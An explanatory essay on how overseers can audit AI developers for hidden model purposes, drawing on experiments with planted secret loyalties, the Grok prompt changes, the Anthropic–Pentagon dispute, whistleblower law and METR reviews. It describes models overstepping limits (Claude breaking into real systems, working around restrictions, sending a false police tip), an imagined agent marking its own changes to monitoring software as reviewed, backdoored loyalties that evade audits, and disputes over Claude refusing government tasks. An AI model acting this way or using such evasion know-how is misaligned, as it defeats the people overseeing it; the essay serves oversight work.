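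Developers can also change a model's purpose after it passes inspection. Elithrion's example in *The Need for Human Friendliness* is an AI designed to carry out the extrapolated wishes of all the humans in the world. Just before launch, the team changes "world" to "room", so the AI will serve only the people present.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that most of what made an AI friendly would be learned and stored in the AI's own internal form. An inspector would need a tool to translate it, and would have to trust whoever supplied the tool. He didn't think this was hopeless, because the team would need reliable tools for its own use, but he warned that it would be much harder than "checking the code to see if the EVIL variable is set to 1".

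His reassurance applies only to an honest team, since a dishonest one could use the same tools to check that its secret was well hidden. Borrowed tools are now a practical problem too, because auditors use AI models to examine other models. Two of the experiments described below used Anthropic's Claude for part of the work, and anyone who audited Anthropic this way would depend on the company under inspection. An auditor can reduce this dependence by using tools from several developers, and by first testing each tool on models with planted behaviours the auditor already knows about.

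Five checks can tell an overseer more than the code does, though each has gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a model specification | Behaviour that contradicts the developer's stated intentions | Behaviour the document doesn't cover |
| Record training data and later changes | Suspicious material and the person who added it | Material that looks harmless, and training that nobody recorded |
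| Test behaviour | Purposes that appear often, or in situations the auditor thinks to try | Purposes that appear only in rare situations |
| Examine the model's internals | Signs of aims that the model doesn't admit to | Signs that nobody knows how to interpret |
| Confirm that the deployed model is the one examined | A swapped or altered model | A hidden purpose that was there all along |

### Stating what the model should do

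A model specification, such as Claude's constitution, states how a developer intends its model to behave. Suppose a model that advises government offices recommends one cloud company in 70% of cases. Without a specification, the developer could say that this was the model's unbiased assessment or a deliberate design choice. If the developer has promised in a specification that the model will not favour suppliers for commercial reasons, an auditor can demand an explanation, and employees who notice the pattern can cite the written promise when they object.

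The document cannot show whether the model follows it, and it may not apply to every version. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes what the model will do, separate software detects harmful use and sometimes intervenes, and customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had weaker protections. Its monitoring software could record risk scores but not intervene, and its usage policy allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

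An auditor who knew only the commercial rules could mistake a permitted use of Claude Gov for a hidden purpose, or a hidden purpose for a permitted use. Each version of a model needs its own specification, confidential if necessary, that lists which limits come from training, which depend on separate software and which exist only in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contractual limits on Claude Gov and could not see how the Pentagon used it.

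### Recording the data and the changes

A complete record of training data would list where each batch came from, who added it and who edited it. An auditor could then search the data for examples that reward the wrong behaviour, which may be easier than finding the behaviour in the finished model.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this with models they had secretly made loyal to a particular politician. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to read 100 random training conversations and rate each one from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 came from the harmful material.

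| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are small, but even one correct alarm would be enough to start an investigation. Still, the monitor's top rating caught fewer than half of the harmful conversations, since a sample of 100 should contain about 12 when their share is 12.5%.

Sampling also works badly when the harmful share is very small. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including any. The monitor would have to read every conversation, or about 30,000 for a 95% chance of coming across a harmful one. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might use data that looks harmless to a monitor. A dishonest team could also leave a stage of training out of the record. An auditor could discover the omission only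 from other evidence, such as unexplained use of chips.

### Grok's altered instructions

The record also has to cover the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. A few lines there can change a chatbot's behaviour without any further training.

xAI blamed unauthorised changes to this prompt twice in 2025. In February, its chatbot Grok briefly ignored sources that mentioned Elon Musk, the company's founder, or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An engineering lead at xAI blamed a rogue employee, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, and the company reversed the change once users pointed it out. The change that made Grok bring up "white genocide" followed on 14 May. xAI's statement, which appears in Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok’s “White Genocide” Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification*,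 said that somebody had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The company did not name the person.

Publishing the prompts was the only remedy xAI promised that outsiders could check. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company wanted the public to comment on every change. xAI did post the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the May change was responsible. xAI later reversed some other prompt changes after Grok gave racist answers. Publishing prompts can help outsiders trace a bad instruction but doesn't stop a company from approving one.

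Published instructions also don't show what a model has learned. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said that when users asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions and looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI rewrote the prompt to discourage this. By this account, the model deferred to its owner even though nobody had deliberately made it loyal. Auditors should therefore test how a model treats its developer's leaders even when nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

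Users noticed the February and May changes to Grok because it behaved strangely in public. If a model favoured one supplier only when officials in one ministry asked for advice, perhaps nobody outside the company would notice.

### Testing behaviour

Most auditors can test a model only by giving it prompts and reading its answers, which is called black-box testing. In 2025, Anthropic researchers published an auditing game meant to measure how well such methods find a hidden objective. One team deliberately trained the objective into a model, and other teams, who didn't know what it was, tried to discover it with different amounts of access. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools that analysed the model's internals could recover the objective, but asking the model directly, with realistic access, never worked.

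Lamerton and Roger then tried black-box methods on their loyal models, which came in three sizes. Each model behaved normally unless a user expressed extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit the chosen politician. In about 70% of such conversations, the model encouraged the user to act on them. It did this in at most one conversation in 40 when that situation was absent, and at most one in 100 when the user favoured a different politician.

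The researchers gave their imaginary auditors different amounts of information and ran five kinds of scripted test, including direct questions and attempts to make the model continue a confession the auditor had begun.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| They can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The situation that sets off this loyalty, but not whom it serves | 0% |
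| Whom the loyalty serves, but not what sets it off | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the test |

Each test produced only 30 answers from each model, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. An automated tool called Petri, which holds longer conversations, also failed to distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was given both the politician and the situation.

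The last row is more encouraging than it looks. If 10% of answers reveal a loyalty, an auditor who collects 30 independent answers has a 96% chance of seeing at least one that does. But the researchers knew what they had planted, whereas a real auditor would have to recognise the revealing answer without knowing what to look for. Detection also fell to at most about 3% in models trained on more diluted harmful data.

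Someone overseeing an AI company can at least guess whom a loyalty might serve. The obvious suspects are the chief executive, the founders, the largest investors and the head of state. The auditor can ask the model the same questions about each of them and check whether any gets special treatment. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, which used full knowledge of the planted behaviour, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4% to 8% for four other politicians. Such comparisons are essential because even without a planted loyalty, the smallest model sometimes gave answers that looked loyal.

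The number of conversations needed rises quickly when the auditor doesn't know which situations trigger the loyalty. Testing 20 people in 1,000 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 400,000 conversations. The auditor would have to start with the most dangerous situations, such as a disputed election or a request to train the next model.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

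| Help given to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| A second AI that wrote many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0%, depending on the kind of prompt |

In the most successful method, the second AI wrote the openings of many different texts, and the suspect model continued them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Models seem to reveal more when they are not acting as assistants. Variety also mattered, because the same technique did no better than ordinary conversation when the investigator had to write each opening itself.

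The averages probably overstate the chance of finding a secret loyalty. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in everyday conversation, while a loyalty might appear only when a particular subject came up. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best method found it 86.6% of the time in one group of models, but gave little advantage in the group that was hardest to audit, which is the kind of model a real conspirator would try to build.

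Models find it difficult to keep some secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes models that received a secret word and then wrote a story. A model given the word "lighthouse" wrote about an old man who climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When the researchers told models to actively hide the word, the models tended to avoid the subject, which was also detectable. Hiding a word for the length of a story is very different from hiding a disposition acquired in training, so these results only modestly support behavioural testing.

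Researchers have shown that hidden behaviour can survive some safety training, so an overseer should not assume that a developer's later work will remove it.

### Examining the model's internals

An auditor who has a model's weights can also examine the calculations inside it. One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into simpler patterns that people can try to label, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text concerns bribery. Auditors can also use steering, which means changing the activity slightly and observing how the answers change. In principle, these methods could expose an aim that never appears in the model's output.

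The evidence that tools using a model's internals work is mixed. Sparse autoencoders helped to recover the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game, but Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from them. Tools that used the internals raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models that were easier to audit, but hardly changed it on another group. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%.

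The investigator may be part of the reason. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator used it too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not form a theory from it. A skilled person or a stronger model might do better with the same tools than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model. An overseer should therefore ask how often an auditing team has found planted behaviours in blind trials, since owning good tools is weak evidence of skill.

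Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internals, but they think doing so could succeed where their black-box tests failed. They point to earlier work in which simple detectors recognised planted behaviours from a model's internal activity. Nobody yet knows whether such detectors would work on a model whose makers had trained it to evade them. If an auditor finds nothing, the model could still have a hidden purpose that the auditor's methods missed.

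### Confirming which model is running

The audit is wasted if the developer then runs a different model. The standard precaution is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string. The auditor records the hash of the model they examined and later compares it with one calculated from the file on the company's servers. The auditor should run the second calculation, or at least watch it, because a company that swapped the file could repeat the old string.

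A matching hash proves only that the weights are the same. Grok's weights could have had the same hash before and after the change of 14 May, because the change was in the prompt. The auditor therefore also needs hashes of the system prompt and the monitoring software, and a list of the tools and databases the model can use. Since companies update these often, the developer should have to report each update and explain which earlier tests still apply.

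The Pentagon's arrangement for Claude met much of this standard. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, after handing over each model, Anthropic could not view the Pentagon's prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. The weights did not change during use. To update Claude, the Pentagon had to replace it with a new model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested the new model first, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests.

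### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

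In its main memorandum, from March, the Pentagon said that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It described the model as a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. After Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access deployed models, the government argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" update instead.

The California court rejected this in August. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI. The law she applied concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreement over a contract. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

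A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under another law, which covers manipulation by "any person". The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

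The two courts considered different laws, so they could reach different results on the two designations without either court being wrong about its own statute. But they also disagreed about the government's motive and gave different weight to Claude's refusals. According to the California order, one refusal occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

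The ruling in Washington was 2-1 and may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

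The auditing experiments support part of the Pentagon's argument, because they show that a buyer can hold an unchanging copy of a model, test it thoroughly and still miss a narrow hidden purpose. But this applies equally to suppliers that accept all the Pentagon's terms, so it is a reason to audit every supplier. It does little to justify singling out Anthropic, which had stated its restrictions openly, unlike a secret loyalty. Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could just not buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

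The appeals court's ruling could also weaken model specifications as a check. A developer that publishes its model's limits may lose government work that it might have kept by hiding them, at least until the model refused an order. The power that worried the court is also the one a developer would use to train military AI to refuse to help with a coup. A buyer could deal with much of the uncertainty by requiring a full list of trained-in limits before signing a contract, testing when the model refuses in realistic missions, and keeping a second supplier ready.

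## Getting information out of the project

A buyer or an auditor can examine only the models a developer hands over, and the developer's own staff usually get the newest ones first. Thousands of people can notice when a public chatbot misbehaves, as they did with Grok, but the users of an internal model all work for the developer. Everyone else depends on what the company reports, what its staff are willing to say, and what outside reviewers see if the company gives them access.

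The public may wait months to hear about a model. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic did not plan to sell the model widely, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

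Internal models can also be more dangerous than public ones. Staff sometimes use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, and a model that does research needs access to training code and computing power. Developers may hold back the models that speed up research most, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an unreleased model, called Model 2, that the company considered slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5. Without that report, outsiders would have had no reliable way to learn that Model 2 existed.

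### What a report on internal use should contain

Under the April 2026 guide, developers should write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The argument has to address both the danger that the model misbehaves by itself and the danger that an employee misuses it. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity.

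| Question | Evidence about the model | Evidence about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Means: could it or they do serious harm? | Results on difficult research and hacking tasks, and on tests of whether it can hide its reasoning | How much more the internal model helps with, say, a biological weapon than a public model does |
| Motive: would it or they want to? | Its behaviour when it seems to be unobserved, and cases where it cheated to get a better score | Vetting for sensitive jobs, and past breaches of security rules |
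| Opportunity: could it or they get away with it? | What it can change without a person's approval, and whether it can beat the safeguards when researchers tell it to try | How many people have each kind of access, and what stops them from copying the weights |

Developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to do harm as models improve. They can rely on access controls and monitoring for a while, if they keep attacking their own defences to find the gaps. In the long run, according to the guide, they will probably have to argue mainly from the model's motives, which are the hardest to measure because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

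A good report should also include the strongest objections to its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether the company skipped a test because it was irrelevant or because the company expected a bad result. Some of the most important facts to report are embarrassing. At least twice, for example, Anthropic accidentally trained models in a way that rewarded or penalised their written reasoning. This can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning, and nobody outside the company could have discovered the mistake from the finished product.

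The guide recommends a new report within 14 days if a change undermines the previous safety case, and a report every three months regardless. The quarterly report catches small changes that add up. For example, a company might give an agent one more permission each week, and no single permission would justify a new report.

One weaker recommendation would require developers to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available models and tools. Suppose public models would give an attacker a 2% chance of success and the internal model 2.5%. If those figures rose to 6% and 6.5% the next year, the added risk would still be half a percentage point, but the total risk would have more than doubled. An overseer should therefore ask for both the added risk and the total risk.

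### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. Both laws require a company to follow the plan it publishes, but neither sets a minimum standard for the plan.

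A company can therefore comply with a plan that requires little. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), complained that the company had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Companies need some flexibility when tests become outdated within months, but a regulator can't enforce commitments that a company hasn't made.

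The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't specify whether this applies to internal use. The accompanying Code of Practice is clearer, requiring companies that sign it to tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or test other models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act relies heavily on disclosure by companies and that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee agents that keep acting between inspections.

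### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the shares at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

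Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it would not enforce them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. The threat may have worked without OpenAI carrying it out, because people who feared losing their savings had a reason to stay quiet.

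On 4 June, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous. They asked companies to tolerate open criticism, stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress concerns about risk, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for people who went public after every other channel had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal.

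Several laws now protect some of these people. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
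| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Illegal conduct, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| US securities law | Staff of listed companies | Fraud against investors | Supervisors, federal agencies and Congress |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | The company and public authorities, and in some cases the public |

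SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and pass reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

But SB 53 covers few employees and few dangers. It excludes most engineers, because their job doesn't include assessing risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a chief executive secretly made a model favour certain suppliers, that probably wouldn't qualify, though staff could still report any violation of SB 53. California's older labour law protects employees generally when they report suspected illegal conduct to the government, but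 not when they report dangers that are legal, which is the gap described in the 2024 letter.

Only the EU directive clearly covers going public, for example when authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent, and how much it would help an engineer employed in San Francisco is uncertain. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people across the industry who report AI security flaws or dangers AI poses to the public, and employees could not sign those rights away.

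### An invented report, from first concern to regulator

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer notices that an internal coding agent has been marking its own changes as reviewed. Some of the changes affect the software that monitors agents.

| Day | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer finds 30 changes that no person approved. | The engineer assumes that the log is faulty and moves on. |
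| 3 | The engineer tells a manager. | The manager has a launch in two weeks and asks the engineer to wait. SB 53 doesn't cover the engineer, whose job is not to assess risk. |
| 10 | A safety evaluator hears about it and uses the anonymous channel. | Only three people knew about the changes, so the company can guess who reported them. |
| 40 | The evaluator gets the first monthly update, which says that an investigation is under way. | The investigators report to the executive who gave the agent its permissions. |
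| 90 | The directors receive a quarterly summary. | Lawyers have shortened the matter to "an access-control issue". |
| 100 | The evaluator writes to the attorney general. | The evaluator isn't sure that the danger is catastrophic in the legal sense, and is afraid to attach confidential logs. |
| 130 | The attorney general's office asks the company for its records. | The company deletes agent logs after 90 days, or nobody in the office can interpret them. |

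If each of these seven steps has an independent 85% chance of going well, all seven will succeed only 32% of the time. SB 53 allows an evaluator to write to the attorney general as soon as they learn of the problem, which can skip several steps. If only three steps remained, the chance of success would be 61%. An overseer can improve the odds further by requiring companies to keep agent logs for several years and by employing someone who can read them.

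Reporting through the company's own channel still has advantages. The company can stop a dangerous agent the same afternoon, which an attorney general can't. It can also resolve false alarms with little effort, and most alarms in a large company will be false. A sensible rule would let staff use both routes at once.

### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, used neither route. In September 2026, he resigned publicly and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies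 should not make such decisions alone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he considered current models low-risk. The two men disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic, even though they agreed about much of the danger.

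By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. It had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the second claim. Robinson's departure matters especially to an overseer because he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, which outsiders rely on.

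On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There is a good case for leaving. A respected safety researcher lends a company skill and credibility, and may make a dangerous project look better supervised than it is. Someone who leaves can speak more freely and can work for a regulator, which will need people who understand how developers test models. Giving up a large salary also gives the public some reason to take the departure seriously.

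The argument for safety-minded employees to stay is that outsiders can't see internal deployment. If they all left, the remaining staff would be unlikely to notice the 30 unapproved changes or be willing to report them. SB 53 mainly protects people in risk jobs, so their replacements would have the same legal protection but might be less inclined to use it. Employees who stay can also refuse to sign off on a model instead of only commenting on it from outside.

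Whether a concerned employee should stay or leave depends on whether their objections change anything. Someone who has delayed a launch or tightened an agent's permissions in the past year probably does more good by staying, but someone whose warnings have changed nothing is mostly providing reassurance. It would help to decide in advance what would justify leaving, because people get used to each small retreat. One such reason might be that the company used a model internally after it failed the company's own test. Threatening to leave may also become less effective as agents take over research jobs, because each resignation would disrupt the company less.

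### Expert opinion in 2023 and practice since

Specialists agreed early that developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own work. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements about what laboratories should do, and 98% agreed with each of the five practices below.

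| Practice | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | Common among leading developers. SB 53 requires large ones to publish summaries. |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Central to most safety frameworks, but several companies have no framework. |
| Let third parties audit models | Partial. Some outsiders test models or review reports, usually on terms the developer sets. |
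| Restrict how people can use models | Common for closed models. Developers can't enforce restrictions on weights that anyone can download. |
| Have people attack the model to find faults ("red teaming") | Routine at leading developers. |

The researchers chose whom to invite, and people who dislike such practices may have ignored the survey. But even if all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, about 54% of those invited would still have supported each practice. The survey is better evidence of what informed people wanted than of what works, since nobody had yet tried many of the proposals.

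Another of the 50 statements was that laboratories should treat internal deployment much like external deployment. Companies have moved towards this more slowly. OpenAI did not introduce an alignment test that could block internal use until GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Anthropic reviews models for 24 hours before staff start using them widely, which is enough time to run automated tests but leaves little time for an outsider to check the results.

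### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The Berkeley nonprofit METR has done the most detailed outside reviews of a developer's risk reports so far. It first reviewed a trial report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with METR's review and an internal one.

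METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also studies AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the danger of a rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without its permission. When one developer makes excuses, comparing it with others in this way helps an overseer see which of those excuses the others also need.

Outside criticism can change a report. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February report, on the dangers of automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public report. It kept both versions of its review available, so readers could see what the reviewers had thought before the company responded.

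The October review covered the August report's chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. That chapter argues, among other things, that Anthropic's models are probably not very good at acting covertly, that known faults would do little harm, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The last point matters for secret loyalties. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, but a model with a hidden purpose would have a reason to approve it.

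Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on only the internal version of the report. They had no access to the company's systems, so they could check the report's argument but not the records behind it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

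METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. An argument that relies on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model, and METR doubted the arguments that would have to replace it. The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public version would have been too optimistic.

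Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the October review. The company removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing from it. Still, a reviewer who needs permission to publish may soften the wording without being asked.

The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

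The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely to be too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Because a doubled pace is one of the tests for automated research in Anthropic's own policy, the public would have learned much more from "nearly two, and perhaps more" than from "not yet".

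With more access, METR also saw more that it could not publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its broad conclusions and a table showing which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second group of experts would be useful.

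### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, also notes that this access raises questions about independence.

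If six reviewers each spent 40 hours a week on the roughly 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag, they would have less than nine seconds per transcript. So they have to sample, and they need to choose the sample themselves.

The ties are a weakness, but METR has published conclusions that its host would not have chosen, which is some evidence of independence. Gyges's objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared the scheme to banking supervision, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR can report a problem publicly but can't order anyone to fix it. Rules on friendships and shared offices would help, as would a second reviewer that the developer did not select.

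### Incidents the public learned about late

METR's work has also helped to uncover incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth break-in, from January.

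The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 85 years of full-time work. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity".

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The September statement may have been accurate, because these cases were milder than a break-in. But it let Anthropic decide how serious an incident had to be to count,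 and readers had no way to know about the less serious ones.

In one of those cases, from July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) quotes the police, who called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". From Anthropic's side, this was a minor fault in a huge set of records, and the company did disclose it. The police were concerned that a believable tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person while nobody at the company knew.

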